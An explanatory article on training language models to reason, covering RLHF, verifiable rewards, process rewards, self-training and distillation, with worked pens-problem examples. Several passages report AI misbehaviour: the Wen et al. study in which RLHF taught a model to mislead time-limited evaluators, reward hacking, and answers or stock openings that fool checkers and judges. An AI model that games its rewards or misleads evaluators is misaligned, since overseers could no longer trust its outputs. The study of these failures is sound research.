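# Training language models to reason: supervised reasoning traces, outcome rewards and process rewards

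## What preference training optimises and what reasoning training changes

Developers first train a large language model, a neural network that continues text, to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. For some years the best-known method for this second phase was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves the model towards answers that people prefer. Reasoning training moves it towards answers that pass a check, or towards sound intermediate steps. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use such training successfully, and says the rest of the industry soon gave it priority.

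### Policies, traces and rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a situation. Here the policy is the language model in training, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

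Many answers contain working before the result. This working is the *reasoning trace*, also called a rationale or a chain of thought. The following example shows a small problem and four rollouts that a policy might produce for it.

> Pens come in packs of 6. Mia buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens. How many are left?

- A: 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15.
- B: 4 × 6 = 28, 28 − 9 = 19.
- C: 9 + 6 = 15.
- D: 6 + 4 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1.

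A is correct throughout. B sets the problem up correctly but multiplies wrongly. C gets the right number by accident, because it adds the pens Mia gave away to the size of one pack, which makes no sense in this problem. D adds the number of packs to a number of pens.

There are two ways to teach a policy to produce more answers like A. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce a supplied text, here A, by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead produces its own rollouts, and each receives a numerical score called a *reward*. The update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, so what the policy learns depends on where the reward comes from.

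### Fitting a reward to people's preferences

Nobody has a formula for what makes an explanation clear or a poem good, but people can tell which of two attempts they like better. RLHF builds a reward from such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their three steps are the classic RLHF pipeline.

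1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This SFT set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs each. On these rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer gives a single number in place of token probabilities.
3. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts, for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy, adjusted the policy to score higher.

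A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learns from pairs. The bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

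Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ that the rater picks the first answer, and so do scores of 12.0 and 11.0. Lambert points out that only the difference counts, so a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

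Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made more probable. For a single comparison, it minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the rater chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the lower-scoring one. The target is noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of people whose rankings they had trained on, and about 70% of the choices of people whose rankings they had not.

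The policy's own training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers over a set of prompts $D$. The second is the *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the reference model would rarely produce. A reward model is trained on comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for odd text can be badly wrong. Without the penalty, optimisation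 drifts towards odd text that happens to score well. InstructGPT's final version also had a third term for next-token training on web text, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks.

The coefficient $\beta$ does more than it may seem to. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

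Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and score 2.0 and 1.0. Counting only these two, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the first answer 73% of the time, exactly the share of raters who prefer it. This rises to 88% with $\beta = 0.5$ and above 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Real runs may not get that far, but a light penalty (small $\beta$) pushes the policy towards near-certainty even when raters only mildly prefer one answer.

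### When raters prefer the wrong answer

A rater compares two responses, A and B. A is the bare line above. B explains in full sentences that Mia starts with 4 packs of 6 pens, which makes 28 in total, and that subtracting the 9 she gives away leaves 19. A rater who multiplies 4 by 6 will choose A. A rater who skims may well choose B, because it looks like a complete, friendly explanation and A is a string of digits. If 73 raters in 100 choose B, the best-fitting reward model scores B one point above A, and the objective pushes the policy towards 28.

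The closest evidence on how real raters weigh length against correctness comes from Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in twelve versions, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and corrected them by hand. Crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on another scale. Correct answers of about 50 words scored 970. Answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors scored 1025, which gives them an expected score of about 58% in a direct match against the shorter, correct answers.

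That gap is small and needs careful interpretation. Crowd raters gave full-length correct answers the highest score, 1091, so they disliked brevity more than errors but did not favour errors themselves. Expert annotators reversed the order, scoring short correct answers at 1029 and long wrong ones at 892. The study also deliberately excluded mathematics questions because they take more effort to judge. A rater who checks can catch a slip in 4 × 6 more easily than a false claim about stress management.

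Other work explains why raters might not check an answer's accuracy, or might check and be misled. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) asked one group of crowd workers to mark specific errors and another to rate overall quality. Factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did. When the researchers instructed the models to write assertively, the crowd workers missed more of the factual errors that the researchers had found. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

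In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments. Evaluators, who had three minutes per question, approved of the model's answers 6 percentage points more often after training than before, but its accuracy barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, so the time limit deliberately made checking hard, but developers most need a good reward for answers that are hard to check.

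Preference training can still improve truthfulness. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising a given text, where raters could compare the answer with the source. RLHF rewards correctness to the extent that raters notice it, but for arithmetic there is an easier way to check answers than asking raters.

### Swapping the preference score for a check

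The pens problem has a known answer, so a program can take the last number in a rollout, compare it with 15 and return a reward without a rater. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the result in this way. The program or model that does the checking is the *verifier*, and a reward that depends only on the final result is an *outcome reward*.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its definition is the RLHF objective with one symbol changed:

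$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The Tülu team set $\alpha$ to 10, while many others use 1. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the method was first going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name would have been too narrow, because some tasks have no single true answer to match. Many different programs can solve one coding task, for example, and all of them can pass the same unit tests (small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other domains where results can be checked, including formal proofs, factual questions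 that can be looked up in a database, and games that end in a win or loss. The check may also give partial credit, such as for the share of unit tests passed. *ReSyn* (2026) mentions that an additional reward for putting the answer in the required format is common.

Tülu 3's gains from the correctness reward were modest. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH. Its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5% on GSM8K, did not improve on that benchmark. Adding the reward model's scores to the correctness reward made the results noisier and lowered performance on GSM8K.

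The new reward is 1 for A and C, which reach the right answer, and 0 for B and D. Suppose the reference model produces A 30% of the time, B 40%, C 5% and D 25%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy multiplies the weights of A and C by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and leaves those of B and D unchanged. After rescaling, A has 69%, B 12%, C 11% and D 8%. Accuracy rises from 35% to 80%, but the share of C also more than doubles. Because the reward treats A and C alike, the fraction of right answers that rest on invalid reasoning stays at one in seven.

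A *process reward* can separate them because it scores individual steps of a rollout. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), which is trained on step labels. Lambert describes the common scheme, in which each step gets 1 for correct, 0 for neutral or −1 for incorrect. Some combination of the step scores then replaces $v(x,y)$ in the objective.

| Solution | Result | Outcome reward | What a judge of steps would find |
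|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | Both steps sound |
| B | 19 | 0 | First step wrong; second subtracts correctly from a wrong number |
| C | 15 | 1 | A true sum that has no bearing on the question |
| D | 1 | 0 | A true sum where the problem needs a product; second step builds on it |

The last column shows why step scores are harder to get than answer checks. A calculator would find no errors in the steps of C and D, because 9 + 6 is 15 and 6 + 4 is 10. Finding their mistakes requires understanding the problem. B's second step subtracts correctly from a wrong number, so whoever writes the labels has to decide whether to mark it correct.

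### What changes and what stays

A preference score estimates how much people like an answer. An outcome reward records whether the result is right, and a process reward records whether a step is sound. RLHF needs human comparisons and a reward model trained on them, whereas RLVR with a rule-based verifier needs problems with answers or tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes removing the reward-model stage as RLVR's main simplification.

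In preference training, Ouyang and colleagues gave one score to each complete response, and a plain correctness check in reasoning training does the same. A rollout of several thousand tokens with one slip in the middle gets a single number under both. Only step scores give finer feedback, because they rate each step separately.

Reasoning training also changes how training can fail, though sources disagree about how much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that a deterministic verifier removes reward-model error, and with it *reward hacking* (raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better) against a flawed reward model. On this account, the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being correct. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) treats hand-designed reward functions as open to hacking, just like learned ones. The second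 view is safer, because the *Guide*'s one exception is large. It covers both C and any program that passes a thin set of tests. RLVR does remove the particular weakness that favoured B, since fluent prose can't earn a reward for answering 19 when the correct answer is 15.

Reasoning training keeps most of the method of preference training, including the form of the objective and the loop of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the policy. Tülu 3 ran RLVR with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, and started PPO's value model (a second network that predicts the expected reward) from a preference reward model because that worked best. Many later systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question and needs no value model. The KL penalty is the part that people most readily drop. For example, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration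 in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the objective as expected reward alone. One argument for dropping the penalty is that it guards against errors in the reward, and a reliable checker makes fewer of them. The Tülu 3 experiments are a reason for caution, though, because the average score across benchmarks usually fell when the team lowered $\beta$ and the policy moved further from its starting point. The answer checker was no worse than before, but it covered only the tasks in the training set.

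### Where the line blurs

RLHF and reasoning training do not divide neatly into learned rewards from people and objective checks. A PRM is a learned model, and its step labels may come from human annotators, so it can inherit their mistakes just as a preference model can. An outcome reward model (ORM) is also learned. It is trained to predict from the text whether the final answer is right, with labels that an answer key can supply. Lambert notes that some researchers have caused confusion by combining the two approaches. They take a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, label the correct one "preferred", and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the pair, which applies the RLHF formula to labels based on correctness. Reasoning models also go through a good deal of RLHF in addition to training on checkable tasks.

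Answer keys also depend on human judgement. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the "correct" choice is the one that three to five human readers settled on without a time limit, which is a far better standard than a judgement made in three minutes.

For its programming task, the same study used a reward that was verifiable in form but modelled on human judgement. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, and they had noticed that their evaluators mostly judged a program by running a couple of simple tests on it. They therefore used an automatic reward of 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training hardly improved the model's results on the full test sets, which averaged 34 tests per problem. However, evaluators, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, approved of its programs 14 percentage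 points more often.

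## Supervised training on written reasoning

A reward can only act on solutions that the policy already writes, while supervised fine-tuning can also teach it solutions written by people or other models. The result of fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on who or what wrote the solutions.

### What the loss counts

For a problem $x$ and a reasoning trace $y$ of $T$ tokens, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

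where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before token $t$. The sum covers every token equally. It has no term for whether the answer is right and gives no extra weight to the steps that decide it.

Solution A of the pens problem (4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15) has 10 tokens if each number and each arithmetic sign counts as one. The policy from the earlier example writes A 30% of the time, B 40%, C 5% and D 25%. Only A and B start with 4, so that token has a probability of 0.70. After "4 × 6 =", the policy writes 24 with probability 30/70 and 28 with probability 40/70. Every other token in A has a probability of 1, given the tokens before it.

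| Token of A | Probability | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| ×, 6, = | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 (the product) | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| The other five | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole trace | 0.30 | 1.20 | |

The last column is one minus the probability, which is how strongly the update raises the token's raw score. Here the update is concentrated on the two places where the policy can go wrong. But if the trace opened with "Okay", a word this policy would write there only 10% of the time, that word would have no bearing on the number of pens and would still add 2.30 to the loss, nearly twice as much as the rest of the trace combined.

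### Solutions written by people

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used reasoning traces written by people. They introduced GSM8K, the set of about 8,500 school word problems that the Tülu team later used. Each problem has a written solution of two to eight steps, and the researchers asked the problem writers to explain their work as fully as possible in their own style. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on the 7,500 training problems, solved 20.6% of the test problems. The same model solved 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Part of that gap may come from a calculator, which the models could use only within a written step.

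Human solutions are expensive, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would need at least a hundred times as many to solve 80% of the problems. Training the 6-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same solutions kept raising its accuracy on a single attempt. But its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, peaked within the first few rounds and then fell sharply, because the model was becoming overconfident and its attempts covered fewer approaches.

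### Filtering the model's own solutions

A model that can already solve some problems can be trained on its own correct solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop on this idea, called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), and applied it to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

1. Show the model a few worked examples (ten, for instance), then have it write a rationale and an answer for each problem in a large training set.
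2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have it try again. If the new rationale reaches that answer, keep it but remove the hint, as if the model had worked unaided.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept so far in this round. Going back to the original, instead of continuing from the latest version, reduces overfitting.
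5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy levels off.

Without the third step, the loop eventually stalls because problems the model can't solve never enter the training data. The hints mattered most for adding long numbers. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and a single round with hints raised this to 32%. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, where the loop reached 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them, compared with 5.8% for a GPT-J trained on bare answers. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, the full loop reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained on bare answers and 73.0% for a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, also trained on bare answers. The starting model must have some ability, since the loop failed with the older and smaller GPT-2 even on addition.

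Sampling several attempts and keeping only those that pass a check is called *rejection sampling*. Repeating it with the improved model is a simple form of *expert iteration*, which Zelikman and colleagues trace to work by Anthony and co-authors in 2017. In the general form, a fast "apprentice" policy makes attempts, and a slower "expert" procedure improves or vets them. The apprentice learns to imitate the result, and the next round starts from the better apprentice. STaR's expert is just a comparison with the answer key. (The filter also approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0, a link that the section on update rules takes up.)

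Like an outcome reward, the filter treats A and C the same. Out of 1,000 attempts by the example policy, it keeps 300 copies of A and 50 of C, and a model that fits this set perfectly will write C 14% of the time, up from 5%. A second round changes nothing, since every attempt now ends in 15 and passes. The hint could make the problem worse, because 9 + 6 is an easy way to reach 15 when the answer is already given.

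Zelikman and colleagues saw both problems. In the addition task, a wrong calculation almost always led to a wrong answer, though less reliably when the model had the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a blind guess is right one time in five, and some of the rationales with correct answers merely asserted that the answer fitted the question. The researchers also tried replacing the hints with more random sampling, so that more varied attempts would yield more correct answers. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse than models trained with neither hints nor the extra randomness. Their written working also degenerated into nonsense. Solutions like C therefore made the models worse, at least on a task where each step has to be right.

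Even so, human-written traces aren't always better. When 20 crowd workers ranked rationales for CommonsenseQA questions, they were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to ones people had written for an earlier dataset. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people, and did not claim that the model reasoned at a human level.

### Traces from a stronger model

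*Distillation* trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or it can train on text the teacher generated, using the ordinary SFT loss. The second approach works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable.

The best-known example in reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers sampled several solutions per problem from an intermediate version of R1 that had already been through one round of reinforcement learning. They kept the correct solutions and discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which they added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The full set averages 5,355 tokens per sample, or about 4.3 billion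 tokens in total.

The team then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt. AIME is an American competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

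| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | No long reasoning | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | R1 traces | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | R1 traces | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B | R1 traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
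| DeepSeek-R1 | Full pipeline | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics but did much worse on science questions and code. The two 32-billion-parameter models in the table started from the same base, but the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 25 points lower on AIME than the one trained on R1's solutions. For a small model, copying R1's solutions therefore worked far better than reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is weaker in general, since R1 got its own ability from a much larger run of it.

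Returns diminish as the training set grows. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, an open collection of reasoning traces generated by another Qwen model. The model reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Extrapolating from this trend, the lab estimated that a score of 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

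### Grading the student's own tokens

Training on A teaches the model what to write after "4 × 6 = 24". It gives no guidance on what to do after "4 × 6 = 28", since A never goes there. *On-policy distillation* closes this gap by having the student write the solution. The teacher then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens itself. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting score for token $y_t$ as

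$$A_t = \log \frac{p_T(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)},$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token after the same preceding text. This score is the token's *advantage*, the number that sets the direction and size of the update. A positive value raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Averaged over the student's own text, $-A_t$ is the KL divergence from student to teacher. In effect, the method keeps the KL penalty from RLHF, puts the teacher in the place of the reference model, and drops the other reward.

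Suppose the student writes solution B: 4 × 6 = 28, 28 − 9 = 19. With invented probabilities for a competent teacher, the scores look like this.

| Token of B | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.31 |
| 28 (the product) | 0.57 | 0.01 | −4.05 |
| 28 (copied into the second step) | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

An outcome reward would give the whole solution a 0. The teacher penalizes the mistake, scores the first token well, and barely penalizes the final 19, because 19 follows from 28 − 9. Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real example, where the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the misguided phrases received the heaviest penalties, and the wrong final answer received none.

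The lab also points out that a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per rollout, whatever its length, whereas token scores provide more the longer the rollout is. It quotes figures from the Qwen3 technical report, in which a distilled student began at 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

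Thinking Machines Lab, which runs a commercial training service, then tried the method on its own student with the 60% score. The student reached 70% after about 77,000 prompts, using between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that more SFT was estimated to need. The figure of a thirtieth applies when the teacher would still have to write the SFT traces. The SFT estimate is an extrapolation, and neither result counts the compute used to train the teacher.

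A cleaner experiment used reinforcement learning to improve a base model, then distilled the improved version back into the original. Distillation recovered the gains in under 10 update steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The lab argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that a student model can skip this search once a teacher has found one.

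Developers have taken up the method quickly. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of several laboratories' technical reports, describes a common approach. Reinforcement learning on one skill tends to weaken another, so developers train separate copies of a model on mathematics, code and other domains, then use all of them as teachers for a single student. DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash were both trained this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten such teachers. They are mostly the same size as the student and differ only in their specialised training. GLM-5's teacher is an earlier version of the same model, used to restore abilities that later training had weakened.

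The teacher can be the same model as the student, but with more information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of a model is given a problem and a reference solution, and it grades the tokens that another copy writes from the problem alone. The reference solution resembles the hint in STaR, but the copy that receives it only grades, so it can't write a contrived path to a known answer. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a different self-distillation experiment, in which a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing accuracy, although the training didn't reward correct answers.

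Several papers examine when dense scores are good. Apple's *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the teacher's guidance with the update that would most increase the student's chance of success. The two agreed much better on wrong solutions than on right ones, where the guidance tended to be noisy. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) argues that training on every token dilutes the signal, so it trains only on tokens where the student is uncertain which line of reasoning to follow and tokens where it confidently writes a wrong intermediate result. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) points out that the usual token-by-token distillation matches the teacher at each position separately and ignores how a token affects the rest of the solution.

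### Where imitation falls short

Small departures add up in long solutions. If a student strays from the kind of text it trained on once in 1,000 tokens on average, only about one rollout in 200 will get through 5,355 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's set, without straying. A student can recover from some departures, and it can learn how from R1's traces, which contain a lot of checking and backtracking that the DeepSeek team says human solutions often leave out. But the traces show recoveries from R1's mistakes, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student will also make mistakes that R1 doesn't.

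A model can drift even when it trains on its own outputs. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a large sample of its own answers, which in theory should have changed nothing. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab suspects that each batch differs slightly by chance from the model's true distribution, and that training on these differences gradually moves the model away from the version that generated the data.

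Another weakness is that the loss gives a word like "Okay" as much weight as a number like 24, so the student learns the teacher's style along with its method. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. A student may, for example, learn to write "Wait, let me check" without learning to check its work. R1's style was partly a product decision. Annotators rewrote some early traces in a conversational first person, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Published samples from the later training set open with phrases such as "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The DeepSeek team warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that it mainly reflects the company's design choices.

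Finally, a student needs a teacher with abilities it lacks. Filtering limits the training set to problems the teacher can solve, and none of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on the benchmarks in the table. A higher-scoring teacher is not always enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the teacher must offer abilities the student was not exposed to in its earlier training, and that the two must reason in compatible ways. In its experiments, teachers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family were statistically indistinguishable from the student's perspective. The specialist teachers in the 2026 recipes gained their extra skill through reinforcement learning, and the DeepSeek team expects that surpassing current models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

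## Outcome rewards and the errors of answer checkers

Reinforcement learning can train a policy to outperform its teachers, but the policy learns whatever behaviour is rewarded. Even for the pens problem, the answer checker has to find the answer in the rollout and recognise it in whatever form the policy wrote it, and it can fail at either step.

### From a rollout to a 1 or a 0

A typical prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around text. A rule-based checker then works in four steps.

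1. Extract the contents of the box. If there is no box, some checkers fall back on the last number in the text.
2. Normalise the answer by removing spaces, units and thousands separators, so that "15 pens" becomes 15.
3. Compare it with the reference answer, either as text, as a number within some tolerance, or as an algebraic expression.
4. Return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The following rollouts for the pens problem would trip up one checker or another.

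| End of the rollout | Checker's rule | Reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 are left of the 24" | Reads the last number, 24 | 0 | 1 |
| `\boxed{fifteen}` | Compares digits only | 0 | 1 |
| `\boxed{15.4}` | Allows a 5% tolerance | 1 | 0 |
| "15 is too low, so `\boxed{19}`" | Reads the first number, 15 | 1 | 0 |

Matching answers is harder when the same expression can be written in different algebraic forms. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of $\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6}$ and $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, which are equal but don't match as text. Small differences in a checker's configuration also affect how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, covers an audit by Xin of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Given the same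 set of rewritten correct answers, the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%.

Developers often add a *format reward* so that the checker can find the answer. The simplest version gives a total reward of $v(x,y) + w f(x,y)$, where $f$ is 1 if the layout is right and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a small weight. With $w = 0.1$, a wrong answer of 19 receives 0.1 if it is boxed and nothing if it isn't, so the policy gets some guidance even on problems it can't solve. The weight has to stay small because the policy can get the format reward without solving the problem. Plesner and colleagues used a penalty instead when they trained models to write programs. A rollout with no marked block of code received −0.25, a program that crashed received 0, and any other program received the share of unit tests it passed.

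### Learned judges and proof checkers

Rule-based checkers work less well when a right answer can be worded in many ways. Gupta and Joshi report that they accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Developers can instead give a language model the response and the reference answer and ask it whether the two match. A language model will recognise "fifteen", but it makes other mistakes. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues that the survey cites, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to MATH-500 problems and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

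Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues, also covered in the survey, tested judges with single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time.

For formal mathematics, a proof checker can replace both rules and judges. The policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows. The program rejects invalid proofs, but it can't detect whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. If someone mistranslated the pens problem as 4 + 6 − 9, Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 1, which is solution D's answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

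### What random errors do to the reward

A *false negative* is a right answer that the checker rejects, and a *false positive* is a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that solutions like C also count as false positives if the designer wants valid reasoning.

Suppose first that errors are random, so that the checker accepts every right answer with the same probability $t$ (the true positive rate) and every wrong answer with the same probability $f$ (the false positive rate). With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is $t$ for a right answer and $f$ for a wrong one. The gap between them is

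$$J = t - f,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If the policy answers correctly a fraction $a$ of the time, its average reward is $at + (1-a)f = f + aJ$. Subtracting this average gives the expected advantage of each kind of answer:

$$\text{right: } t - (f + aJ) = (1-a)J, \qquad \text{wrong: } f - (f + aJ) = -aJ.$$

Both advantages are proportional to $J$, and the false positive rate no longer appears as a separate term. The example policy solves the pens problem 35% of the time, which gives these values.

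| $t$ | $f$ | $J$ | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.325 | −0.175 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

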